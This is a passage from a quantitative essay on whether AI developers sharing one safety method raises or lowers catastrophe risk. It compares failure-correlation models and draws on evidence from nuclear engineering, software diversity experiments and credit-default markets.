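With one developer, correlation has no effect, so the risk depends only on the method's failure probability, p. With two or three developers, halving p lowers the risk more than raising the correlation, ρ, from 0.2 to 0.8 does. With four or more, raising ρ lowers it more. With fifty, halving p alone takes 7 points off the mix's risk, while raising ρ alone takes off 54.

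The last row comes from letting N grow without limit in the formula. The chance that every separate draw comes out safe, (1 − p)^N, shrinks to zero, so at least one developer is practically certain to fail whenever they draw separately. The only safe futures left are those in which one draw decides for everyone and that draw is good. These have probability ρ(1 − p), and therefore

U approaches 1 − ρ(1 − p).

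Halving p from 10% to 5% raises 1 − p only from 0.90 to 0.95, while raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples it. Better methods can't bring the limit below 1 − ρ as long as each developer has some fixed chance of failing. This limit matters only when N is large compared with 1/p. With fifty developers at 0.1% each, U would be below 5% even if their failures were independent, and halving p would still nearly halve the risk.

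The break-even quality gap also widens. With fifty developers and the running example's correlations, a shared method could fail 77% of the time and still tie with a mix at 10%. The approximate threshold, 40.2 ÷ 10.8, would put the break-even p_s at only 37%, but the approximation is useless once Np is as large as 5. At the 77% tie, both choices lead to catastrophe in about four futures out of five, so the tie is hardly an argument for adopting a bad method. Cutting the number of developers from fifty to five would help much more, lowering U from 81.6% to 34.8% under the mix and from 22.5% to 8.5% under standardization.

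Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, found that adding agents has the same effect when all of them mean well. In their model, each agent estimates whether an initiative would do good, and any one of them can go ahead alone. In one case, the initiative is harmful and each agent has a 16% chance of misjudging it. With four independent agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as more agents join.

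As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues consider letting the tallest agent decide for everyone. This is equivalent to a common draw with ρ = 1, so the risk returns to 16% however many agents there are. They don't recommend it, partly because the group would then have no protection from that agent's errors and biases. They prefer that agents defer to existing institutions, such as laws, which also replace many separate judgments with one. A shared safety method offers the same kind of protection, and its users are just as exposed to flaws in the one judgment they share.

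How large N might get depends on what counts as an attempt. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 AI models will have been trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by the end of 2028. If every such model were a separate attempt, an N of 50 would be near the bottom of that range. But one company usually trains several of these models with much the same staff, code and safety method, so their failures are probably far from independent. The effective number of attempts should therefore grow more slowly than the number of models.

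## Separating flaws in the method from each developer's own mistakes

The common-draw model takes the failure correlation as given. Asking why developers fail makes it easier to judge how high that correlation would be. A developer may fail because its safety method has a hidden flaw, which would also cause every other developer using that method to fail. Or it may make a fatal mistake of its own, such as skipping a test or setting up a monitor incorrectly.

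Let q be the probability that a method has such a flaw, and e the probability that a given developer makes a fatal mistake of its own. Suppose for now that all the flaws and mistakes are independent. The developers all come through safely if every method in use is sound and nobody makes a fatal mistake. If the developers use M different methods between them, then

U = 1 − (1 − e)^N × (1 − q)^M.

If some methods are more likely to be flawed than others, the last factor becomes the product of (1 − q) over the methods in use.

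If q = 5% and e = 2% (again illustrative figures), a method shared by five developers is flawed in 50 of 1,000 futures. In about 91 of the other 950, at least one developer makes a fatal mistake of its own. That makes 141 futures with a failure, so U is 14.1%.

| Methods in use (M) | Chance that all of them are sound | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standardization) | 95.0% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 18.4% |
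| 3 | 85.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 26.4% |
| 5 (a different method each) | 77.4% | 30.1% |

Each developer's own chance of failing is 6.9% in every row (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). U rises down the table only because there are more methods that could be flawed.

The number of methods also affects which improvement helps more. Under standardization, halving e lowers U from 14.1% to 9.7%, while halving q lowers it to 11.9%. With five methods, halving e lowers U from 30.1% to 26.4%, while halving q lowers it to 20.4%. So once everyone shares a method, most of the remaining risk comes from each developer's own mistakes.

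The correlation between two developers who share a method follows from q and e:

ρ = q(1 − e)/p, where p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e).

The correlation is the share of a developer's failures caused by the method alone. In the example, a developer fails in 69 of 1,000 futures, and in 49 of those it made no fatal mistake of its own, so the correlation is 49 ÷ 69, or 0.71. Standardization in the running example (p = 5%, ρ = 0.8) corresponds to a method with a 4% chance of a flaw and developers with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake.

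A high correlation can therefore be a sign of careful developers. If e falls from 2% to 1%, ρ rises from 0.71 to 0.83, because a smaller share of failures come from the developers' own mistakes.

### The beta factor in nuclear engineering

This division closely resembles the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures caused by events that disable its whole group. K. N. Fleming set out the model in a 1974 report for the reactor company General Atomic. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), which Fleming helped write, describes it as the first model applied to common-cause failures in practical risk studies. When failures are rare, the shared part of the failure probability corresponds to q and the rest to e, so β in the example is about 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.

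Typical values for nuclear equipment are much lower. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested a β of 0.1 in the companion volume for a first, deliberately cautious analysis of a plant's systems. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier guide whose data ranged from 0.07 to 0.4.

If β were only 0.1 for AI developers who share a method, the higher correlation from standardization would lower U only slightly. Suppose that each developer still has a risk of about 7%, but that 0.7 percentage points come from the method and 6.3 from the developer's own mistakes. U is then 28.3% with one method and 30.3% with five. The gap is two percentage points, compared with sixteen in the table.

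The nuclear values are a poor guide to β for AI developers. They mostly describe equipment that engineers have tried to protect against failures with a common cause, whereas developers who adopt the same method deliberately share a possible cause of failure. Even for nuclear plants, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises analysts to use a published β only for screening or as a benchmark, because the value depends on how the source defined a component and a failure.

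The estimate of β also depends on how the plants ran their tests. Suppose a record of paired pumps contains 90 failures of one pump alone and five of both together. If the plants always tested both pumps at once, the estimate is 10%. If they tested one pump at a time, and the second only when the first had failed, the estimate is about 5%.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as equipment improves. The work that makes each component more reliable might remove shared faults and separate ones equally well, or it might mostly remove the separate ones, in which case β would rise. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. One software experiment points to a rise. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project known as KFK, in which programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program from one specification. They found 104 faults, 12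 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of the 12 from the specification, which left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification.

If AI companies' tests work the same way, they will catch many of each company's own mistakes but a smaller share of the flaws in a shared method. The correlation between their failures would then rise as the companies became safer.

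Operating records also show that a shared cause often disables only part of a group, and according to the Commission's procedures, the beta-factor model tends to be too pessimistic for groups of more than three or four components. That error is on the safe side for backup pumps. But when each AI developer could cause a catastrophe alone, assuming that a flaw makes every developer using the method fail is too optimistic about standardization, because for a given failure rate per developer, the chance of at least one failure is lowest when they all fail together.

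Suppose that a method has a 10% chance of a flaw, and that a flaw independently gives each developer using the method a 50% chance of failing. Each developer still has a 5% chance of failing because of its method. With five methods, U is still 30.1%, but with one method it rises from 14.1% to 18.4%. Standardization therefore keeps about three quarters of its advantage.

US regulators now use a more flexible model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such estimates by cause in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that have to start on demand, about 1.1% of failure events disable both pumps. The figure is 1.5% for errors in design, manufacture or installation, 1.9% for human error in operation and maintenance, and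 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or heat. Design errors seldom disable both pumps, but the 1.5% figure probably understates the effect of a flaw in the design itself, because the category includes installation errors that affect only one pump. Failures caused by human error are more likely than the average failure to disable both pumps. In the AI model, a mistake that several companies make because they follow the same bad instructions belongs under q, even though people at each company made it.

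### Standardizing on a method from the mix

Suppose each of the five developers uses a different method. Four of the methods have a 2% chance of a hidden flaw and the fifth has a 17% chance, so the average is still 5%. With e at 2%, U is 30.8%. If everyone adopts one of the four better methods, U is 11.4%. If everyone adopts the worst one, U is 25.0%, still lower than when each developer uses a different method.

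Standardizing on the bad method makes it more likely that nobody fails, because the mix already depends on that method. Under the mix, nobody fails only if all five methods are sound. If everyone uses the bad method, it is the only one that has to be sound. Provided that the developers would make the same mistakes of their own in either case, every future that is safe under the mix is also safe under standardization. The same reasoning applies to any method in the mix, even if the methods' flaws are correlated.

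If the shared method comes from the mix and e does not change, there is no need to calculate break-even values. A method from outside the mix is not guaranteed to be better. Compared with five methods that each have a 5% chance of a flaw, it is better only if its own chance of a flaw is below 22.6%, the chance that at least one of the five is flawed.

This is an argument for having one method, but the choice of method still matters, because choosing the bad one leaves U more than twice as high as choosing a good one. It also multiplies the average number of failures by 2.7 and, for each of the four developers who switch, raises the failure probability from 4.0% to 18.7%.

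Uneven quality by itself does some harm to a mix. If five independent developers each have a 10% chance of failing, U is 41.0%. If four have a 5% chance and one has a 30% chance, the average is still 10%, but U is 43.0%. In the extreme case, one developer has a 50% chance of failing, the others have none, and U is 50%. For two independent developers, U is the sum of their failure probabilities minus the product. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two probabilities are equal, so unequal probabilities give a higher U.

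A regulator who knows only the average failure probability of a mix of independent developers will therefore underestimate the mix's risk, though by only two percentage points in the first example. A shared method can bring the worst developer up to the standard of the others if that developer's failures came from a bad method, but it helps much less if they came from carelessness.

Partial standardization also lowers U, but only when it removes a method from use. With two methods in use, U is 18.4% whether the developers split four to one or three to two. If three developers use method A and two use method B, persuading one of the three to switch to B doesn't change U, because the other two would still fail if A were flawed. In the table, going from five methods to two lowers U by 11.7 points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 4.3, slightly more than removing any single earlier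 method.

An improved method can therefore raise total risk when only one developer adopts it. Suppose all five share a method with a 5% chance of a flaw, and one switches to a new method with a 1% chance. Its own failure probability falls from 6.9% to 3.0%, but U rises from 14.1% to 15.0%, because the other four are still exposed to the old method's flaw and there is now a second method that could be flawed. If all five switch, U falls to 10.5%. Going first can still be worthwhile, since the others may follow, but total risk falls only when nobody uses the old method any more.

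### A method that fits some developers badly

All this assumes that developers make fatal mistakes equally often whichever method they use, which may well be false. A method that works at the company that invented it may depend on that company's tools, the design of its models, or people who know from experience when a result looks wrong, so staff at other companies might apply it badly.

Consider five developers that move from five methods to one, where each method has a 5% chance of being flawed (q) and each developer starts with a 2% chance of making its own mistake (e). If e rises above 5.9% after the move, the extra mistakes outweigh the benefit of having only one method that could be flawed. That would be nearly a threefold increase, but it is conceivable for companies that give up methods they know well.

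The guarantee for methods from the mix fails for the same reason. Suppose the bad method in the earlier example has no hidden shared flaw, but is so hard to apply that each user separately has a 17% chance of getting it fatally wrong. If one developer in a mix uses it, it does as much harm as before, and U is 30.8%. If all five use it, U is 64%. Sharing a method that might itself be wrong concentrates its failures in a few futures, whereas sharing one that people often misapply gives more developers a separate chance to fail.

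Poor fit does less damage if it affects only one developer. If the other four stay at 2%, sharing one method is safer than using five until the fifth developer's chance of a fatal mistake reaches about 20%. The fifth developer can also keep its own method while the others share one. That gives a U of 18.4%, which is better than having all five share once the fifth developer's chance of a fatal mistake with the shared method exceeds 6.9%.

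The threshold is 6.9% because that is the total risk the fifth developer adds when it uses its own method, counting both a possible flaw in that method and the developer's own mistakes. If it joins the others, the group already bears the risk of a flaw in the shared method, so the developer adds only its chance of a fatal mistake.

However, the shared method makes the developer itself less safe if it raises e above 2%. At 5%, joining the others raises the developer's failure probability from 6.9% to nearly 10% but lowers U from 18.4% to 16.8%. A company that looks only at its own failure probability would therefore refuse a standard that makes a catastrophe less likely. A standards body would allow too many exceptions if it granted them on those grounds, but allowing none would sometimes force a company to use a method that it can't apply safely.

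### Flaws common to every method

Different methods may also share a weakness. Let c be the probability of a flaw that defeats every available method, so that no choice among them helps. Then

U = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)^N × (1 − q)^M.

Adding a common flaw with probability c = 10% to the original example raises U from 14.1% to 22.7% with one method, and from 30.1% to 37.1% with five. The gap shrinks from 15.9 points to 14.3 because the common flaw multiplies the chance of safety by 0.9 in both cases. The common flaw can't change which choice is safer unless c is 100%, when both are certain to fail.

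The gap shrinks much faster if the common flaw is already part of each method's 5%. Suppose half of that 5% comes from a weakness that all the methods share. Under standardization U is still 14.1%, because when everyone uses one method, it makes no difference whether its flaw also exists in others. With five methods U falls from 30.1% to 22.6%, and the correlation between developers rises from 0 to 0.35. If the whole 5% is common, the five methods always fail together, and U is 14.1% either way.

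A weakness of this kind would explain why the running example's mix has a correlation of 0.2 rather than zero. A shared flaw with a probability of about 2.2% would be enough if each developer also had an 8% chance of failing for its own reasons.

Engineers have often found faults shared by systems that were meant to be different. Based on operating experience, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered it reasonable to treat diverse components as independent unless they contain identical parts. In its current handbook for analysts, the Commission cites a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the shaft packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup feedwater pumps. Using two kinds of drive gave no protection against a fault in a part that both pumps needed. AI safety methods that look different might similarly depend on the same tests or training data.

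Software gives more systematic evidence, because researchers have paid separate teams to write the same program. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program that decides when to launch a missile interceptor. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR* recounts that the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases too often for their failures to be independent. Even so, groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, so the versions' faults were far from identical. Bishop reports that the programmers tended to make similar mistakes, although the researchers had reviewed the specification carefully. Some critics objected that the programmers were students.

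Separate teams can therefore share faults for at least two reasons. They start from the same description of the problem, and they find the same parts of it hard. In another project that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished versions, every remaining fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the written requirements. Yet a common source of error does not always produce common failures. Five of the seven faults each appeared in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently.

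Both findings suggest that if developers used a mix of AI safety methods, their failures would be positively correlated, but less so than if they all shared one method. The findings can't show how much less, because an AI safety method, unlike a missile program, has no known correct output for each test case.

Common flaws can also become rarer. In a later flight-control experiment, the organisers began with a better specification and sent every correction to all the teams. Bishop reports that no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. Reducing c would help AI developers whether or not they share a method. In the example, lowering c from 10% to 5% reduces U from 22.7% to 18.4% under standardization and from 37.1% to 33.6% with five methods.

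## Why one correlation figure does not settle the risk

For five developers, the failure probability p and the failure correlation ρ determine only the total number of failures and the total number of failing pairs, meaning cases in which two particular developers fail in the same future. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.25, then 1,000 futures contain 500 failures and 325 failing pairs. A future in which all five developers fail contains ten pairs, while a future with two failures contains one. The 325 pairs can therefore be concentrated in a few disastrous futures or spread across many milder ones, and U depends on how they are distributed.

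Mori and colleagues compared three models of default among their fifty Japanese companies, all with the same p and ρ. The models give the same chance that one company defaults and the same chance that a second follows, but different chances from the third default onwards. In the model taken from the physics of magnets, three defaults make it almost certain that all fifty companies default. Market prices implied instead that the chance of a further default levels off at about 35% after five defaults. None of the three models fitted the prices well.

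### Three models with the same p and ρ

At p = 10% and ρ = 0.25, the common-draw model gives U = 33.2% for five developers, while two other standard models give about 29%.

The beta-binomial model is a varying-rate model in which the shared failure rate θ follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, trace the model's use to studies of toxic chemicals, where researchers counted the affected fetuses in each litter. The distribution's two parameters, here α = 0.3 and β = 2.7, give p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

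An urn gives the same probabilities without any calculus. It starts with 3 black balls and 27 white ones, and black means failure. Each developer draws a ball, then puts it back together with ten more of the same colour. The first developer comes through with probability 27/30. If it does, the urn holds 37 white balls out of 40 when the second developer draws, and so on. The chance that nobody fails is

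27/30 × 37/40 × 47/50 × 57/60 × 67/70 = 0.900 × 0.925 × 0.940 × 0.950 × 0.957 = 0.712,

so U is 28.8%. The factors rise because each success is evidence that the shared failure rate is low. In general, after j developers have come through, Hisakado and colleagues give the next one's chance of doing so as

[(1 − p)(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [1 + (j − 1)ρ].

The one-factor Gaussian copula starts from a hidden score for each developer, which one can think of as a safety margin. The score follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the developer fails if it falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all developers and the rest is the developer's own:

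score = √r × common part + √(1 − r) × own part.

Both parts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the latent correlation r is the correlation between two developers' scores. For p = 10%, the threshold is −1.28. With r = 0.5, each developer fails 3.5% of the time if the common part is average, 21% if it is one standard deviation worse than average, and 57% if it is two standard deviations worse. Averaging over the common part gives U = 29.2%.

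| Model (N = 5, p = 10%, ρ = 0.25) | At least one fails (U) | A third fails, given that two have | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-draw | 33.2% | 79% | 2.5% |
| Beta-binomial | 28.8% | 46% | 0.5% |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 29.2% | 48% | 0.6% |

In the common-draw model, most pairs of developers that fail together do so in futures where every developer fails. Most of the other failures therefore happen alone, and each one makes a future unsafe that could have been safe.

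The gap between the models' estimates grows with the number of developers. With fifty companies and the p of 1.65% and ρ of 6.55% that Mori and colleagues inferred, the chance of at least one default is about 53% under the common-draw model and about 30% under the beta-binomial model.

### Latent correlation is not failure correlation

A latent correlation of 0.5 in the copula corresponds to a failure correlation of about 0.25 when p is 10%. The failure correlation is lower because it depends only on whether each score is below the threshold, and two scores can move together without both crossing it. It also changes with p, and the same latent correlation gives a failure correlation of about 0.12 when p is 1%.

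Mistaking a latent correlation for a failure correlation makes a group of developers look safer than it is. Someone who enters a latent correlation of 0.5 as ρ in the common-draw formula gets a U of 25.5%, but the copula the 0.5 came from gives 29.2%. The running example's failure correlations, 0.8 under standardization and 0.2 under the mix, correspond to latent correlations of about 0.97 and 0.42. An expert who says that two developers' safety is "80% correlated" could easily mean the latent figure, so anyone asking for an estimate needs to specify which correlation they want.

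Unequal developers create another trap. Tzani and Polychronakos (2009), in *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage*, show that two failure correlations of 1 and less than 1 can describe equally complete overlap. If A is less likely to fail than B, the highest possible failure correlation between them is

√[p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A))].

If a careful developer has a 5% chance of failing and a careless one has a 20% chance, the correlation between their failures can't exceed 0.46. That value looks moderate, but it means the careless developer fails in every future in which the careful one does. Four careful developers and one careless one have a U of 35% if they fail independently, and 20% if their failures overlap as much as possible.

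### Slepian's inequality

In the copula, U cannot increase as latent correlation rises. This follows from an inequality that David Slepian proved in *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962). The inequality applies to any group of normally distributed scores. If the correlation between some of them rises and none of the other correlations fall, the chance that every score stays above its threshold, which here means that no AI developer fails, cannot decrease.

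*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) explains that the proof uses an older formula, Plackett's identity. As the latent correlation between developers A and B rises, the probability that nobody fails changes at a rate equal to the product of two quantities. The first is the probability density at the point where A and B are both exactly at their thresholds. The second is the probability that all the other developers are above their thresholds, given that A and B are at theirs. Neither quantity can be negative, so more correlation cannot reduce the probability that nobody fails.

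Unlike the one-factor formula, the inequality allows correlations to differ between pairs and p to differ between developers. It also holds beyond the bell curve. *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) states it for elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some in which extreme scores are much more common. But it does not hold for random quantities in general, and it does not cover comparisons between a group that follows the copula and one that does not.

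### Insurance against the first default

Banks have traded first-to-default baskets, whose value depends on the same probability. In these contracts, an investor insures someone against the first default in a group of companies. GlobalCapital's *First-To-Default Baskets* gives the example of an investor who sells $10 million of this protection on five companies. When one company defaults, the investor pays for the loss and the contract ends, so a second default costs the investor nothing. Similarly, a second failure would add little to the harm from an irreversible loss of control.

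*Banks look to boost first-to-default baskets* reports that sellers of insurance against the first default in a group of companies typically receive a lower premium when the companies are highly correlated. GlobalCapital's *Sensitivity Of First-To-Default Baskets* describes the same effect for five companies that each cost 1% a year to insure separately. Insuring the first default would be worth about 1% a year, the same as insuring one company, if all five always defaulted together, and nearly 5% if their defaults never coincided.

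In lecture slides, David Li, an early developer of the copula method in finance, values an even closer match, a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. If we ignore interest and the seller's profit, the contract's fair price in dollars is U, so the copula figures used above would give a price of 29 cents.

Traders in the same market could not match its prices with one correlation figure. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009), in *Credit Models and the Crisis*, describe how traders valued insurance on slices of the losses from 125 companies, such as losses between 3% and 6% of the total. Traders assumed that all 7,750 pairs of companies had the same latent correlation. When they worked backwards from market prices to find it, each slice gave a different answer, although all the slices covered the same companies. For the fifty Japanese companies on one day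 in August 2005, Mori and colleagues report correlation figures from 1.2% to 13.5%. Hull and White, in *Valuation of a CDO and an nth to Default CDS*, found that a copula built from distributions with fatter tails matched the prices of such slices reasonably well, so the mismatch came partly from how the standard model made defaults cluster.

### Limits that hold for every pattern of failures

Traders could check their models against prices, but nobody has prices or records for catastrophic AI failures. It is therefore useful to know how much U could vary if p and ρ were correct and nothing else were known.

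Let S₁ be the expected number of failures in a future, and S₂ the expected number of failing pairs. For N developers,

S₁ = Np and S₂ = [N(N − 1)/2] × [p² + ρp(1 − p)].

With five developers at p = 10% and ρ = 0.25, the expected number of failures (S₁) is 0.5, and the expected number of pairs in which both developers fail (S₂) is 0.325. The next table compares two combinations of failures and pairs for each possible number of failures.

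| Failures in one future | Failing pairs | Failures − 2/5 × pairs | 2/3 × failures − 1/3 × pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

U is the average of a score that is 1 for every future with a failure and 0 for every other future. The third column is never lower than that score and the fourth is never higher. Averaging each column over all futures therefore gives limits on U:

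2/3 × S₁ − 1/3 × S₂ ≤ U ≤ S₁ − 2/5 × S₂.

For these five developers, U must lie between 22.5% and 37.0%. *Upper Bound on Error Exponent of Regular LDPC Codes* (2008) uses the same kind of outcome-by-outcome comparison to derive the lower limit, which statisticians know as the Dawson–Sankoff bound. The general limits are

2S₁/(r + 1) − 2S₂/[r(r + 1)] ≤ U ≤ S₁ − 2S₂/N,

where r is 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁.

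The ratio 2S₂/S₁ is the average number of other developers that fail alongside a developer that fails, here 1.3. U is lowest when each failing developer has one or two others failing with it, the whole numbers nearest that average. U is then 22.5%, with exactly two developers failing in 17.5% of futures and exactly three in another 5%. U is highest when developers fail either alone or all together. It is then 37.0%, with a single developer failing in 33.75% of futures and all five in 3.25%. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* proves that the lower limit is the best that S₁ and S₂ alone can give, by constructing events that reach it.

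For larger groups, the range of possible outcomes can be very wide. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) studied 100 borrowers who each have a 1.7% chance of default, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. They asked how many defaults a lender should prepare for to have at most a 1% chance of seeing more. The answer could be anything from 1 to 93, and the beta-binomial model gives 57. They also show that every pattern with a given p and ρ that treats all borrowers alike is a mixture of patterns that each involve at most three different numbers of defaults. The two extreme patterns for the five developers are of this kind, since one involves 0, 2 or 3 failures and the other 0, 1 or 5.

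Knowing how often three developers would fail together would narrow the range a great deal. If each group of three among the five developers fails together in 1.5% of futures, as in the beta-binomial model, U must lie between 26.5% and 30.4%. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) gives general limits that use groups of three or more. For AI, however, an estimate of how often three developers would fail together is even harder to defend than an estimate for two.

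### When the more correlated group is riskier

Within these limits, a group with a higher correlation can also have a higher risk, even when p is the same. At p = 10% and ρ = 0.25, U can be as high as 37%. At p = 10% and ρ = 0.1, U can be as low as 31%, if one developer fails alone in 12% of futures and exactly two fail in another 19%. Someone who saw only the two correlations would choose the group with ρ = 0.25 and could face six percentage points more risk.

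How much this matters depends on why failures coincide. In the pattern that gives 31%, three developers never fail in the same future, and it is hard to think of a flaw in a safety method that would never affect more than two developers. If failures coincide because the developers share an unknown failure rate θ, the limits on U are tighter. U is then between 26.5% and 34.1% at ρ = 0.25 and at least 34.3% at ρ = 0.1, so the more correlated group is always safer, though sometimes only slightly. A smaller difference in correlation would not guarantee this, because U can reach 35.5% at ρ = 0.2 even with a shared rate.

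The highest of these values occur when θ is either 100% or one fixed lower rate, as in the model with a hidden flaw in a shared method. So for a given p and ρ, no other model with a shared rate gives a higher U. For the 34.1%, the method has a 2.7% chance of a flaw that makes everyone fail, and each developer has a 7.5% chance of a fatal mistake of its own. The model is still not cautious about standardization in every respect, because a flaw that affects only some of a method's users would also lower ρ.

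### Testing the running example

In the running example, standardization has a lower p and a much higher ρ. The limits show that its advantage holds for any pattern of failures.

| Five developers | Lowest possible U | Beta-binomial | Common-draw | Highest possible U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization (p = 5%, ρ = 0.8) | 6.0% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Mix (p = 10%, ρ = 0.2) | 24.0% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 38.8% |

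Even if failures cluster in the worst possible way under standardization and in the best possible way under the mix, the mix is still 2.7 times as risky. The range for standardization is narrow because a correlation of 0.8 allows little variation in how failures cluster. When one developer fails, an average of 3.2 of the other four also fail, so most failures have to occur in futures where nearly every developer fails.

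The upper limit also says something about the effective number of attempts. For a given p and ρ it equals

p[N − ρ(N − 1)] − (N − 1)(1 − ρ)p².

The first term, p times the effective number of attempts, is the quick estimate of U. The second term only subtracts from it, so the quick estimate can overstate U but never understate it, no matter how failures cluster.

The break-even values are much less robust than the ranking. Under the common-draw model, standardization remains the safer choice until the shared method's failure probability reaches 24.6%. If nothing is known about how failures cluster, standardization is certain to be safer only up to 14.2%, and certain to be riskier only above 34.3%. If experts think a shared method fails 5% of the time, the true probability could therefore be almost five times as high before standardization became riskier under the common-draw model, but only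 2.8 times as high before the choice depended on clustering.

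## When several failures are needed or losses escalate

If a catastrophe requires more than one failure, standardization can be riskier even when the shared method is better. The table shows the risk in the running example for each number of failures required, using the common-draw model. The last column gives the highest failure probability that a shared method with a correlation of 0.8 could have and still match the mix's risk.

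| Failures needed for catastrophe | Standardization | Mix | Break-even p_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 34.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The mix becomes safer than standardization when a catastrophe requires three failures. Under standardization, 85 of 1,000 futures contain a failure, and all five developers fail in 40 of those, so requiring more failures can exclude only the other 45. Under the mix, 348 futures contain a failure, but only one developer fails in 262 of them, so requiring two failures excludes those 262. Standardization is still safer when two failures are required, but only because its method is better. The break-even failure probability for that method is 9.0%, which is below the mix's 10%.

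How failures cluster matters more here than it did for the any-failure probability. Under the beta-binomial model with the same p and ρ, the two choices are almost equal when three failures are needed, at 4.9% for standardization and 4.8% for the mix. When all five are needed, the mix's advantage is much larger, at 0.3% against 3.2%, because the model spreads the mix's joint failures over futures in which two, three or four developers fail.

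If nothing is known about how failures cluster, p and ρ do not determine which choice is safer when all five developers must fail. The probability that all five fail could be as low as 1.2% under standardization and as high as 2.8% under the mix. But that would require a strange pattern in which exactly four developers fail in most of the bad futures under standardization.

### The all-failure threshold

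Nuclear plants have protection systems that fail only if every part fails. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky describe parallel channels of different designs. Each channel reads the plant's data separately and can trigger a safe shutdown.

For AI developers, the matching quantity is the all-failure probability. In the common-draw model, all N developers fail with probability p if they share a draw and p^N if they draw separately. Therefore

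all-failure probability = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^N.

When p is small, p^N is tiny, and unless ρ is close to zero the first term is almost the whole sum. Standardization then has the lower all-failure probability only if

p_s × ρ_s < p_m × ρ_m.

To be no worse, a shared method must now reduce the failure probability by at least the same factor by which it raises the correlation. In the running example, the correlation rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, so p_s must fall below a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%. The shared method's failure probability is 5%, twice that threshold.

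The test is much harder to pass if developers in the mix fail fully independently and a shared method makes everyone fail together. All five developers in the mix would fail with probability 0.1^5, or 0.001%, so the shared method would have to fail less often than that. This means failing less than one ten-thousandth as often as each method it replaced, and no AI safety method could plausibly show that large an improvement.

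However, this figure holds only if the mix's correlation is exactly zero. At a correlation of just 0.01, the chance that all five developers in the mix fail rises about a hundredfold, to 0.1%, and the threshold for the shared method rises with it. The chance that at least one fails barely changes, falling from 41.0% to 40.6%. So someone who believes that all the developers must fail needs to know whether the mix has any common weakness at all, even one too small to matter if a single failure is enough.

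### How many different methods it takes

The model that separates flaws in a method from each developer's own mistakes shows how much diversity would help. Suppose again that each method has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw and each developer has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake.

| Developers using each method | At least one fails | At least three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (standardization) | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
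| 3 and 2 | 18.4% | 5.3% | 0.25% |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 1 each | 30.1% | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

If a catastrophe requires all five developers to fail, a second method removes 95% of the risk, but if three failures are enough, it slightly increases the risk. Three developers still share a method, and one flaw can make all three fail. For the same reason, a second encryption product did nothing to protect the industrial motor from sabotage. Diversity starts to help when each method has fewer users than the number of failures that would cause a catastrophe.

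A regulator who wanted diversity would therefore have to track how many developers use each method, not just how many methods are in use.

Flaws common to every method limit how much diversity can reduce risk. Adding a 10% chance of such a flaw raises the all-failure probability to 14.5% under standardization and to 10.0% with five methods. Almost all of the risk with five methods then comes from the common flaw, and it is still more than two thirds of the risk under standardization.

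### Losses that grow faster than the number of failures

Some failures are harmful without being catastrophic. Suppose AI systems from five companies help run hospitals and payment networks. If one company's system breaks down, its customers can move to another. But if all five break down in the same month, customers have nowhere to move, so the fifth failure does more harm than the first.

A simple model sets the loss from k failures at k^s. Five failures are then five times as bad as one if s is 1, and 25 times as bad if s is 2. An irreversible loss of control corresponds to s = 0, where the loss is 1 however many developers fail, so the average loss equals the probability that at least one developer fails.

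| s | Loss if all five fail | Average loss, standardization | Average loss, mix | Break-even p_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
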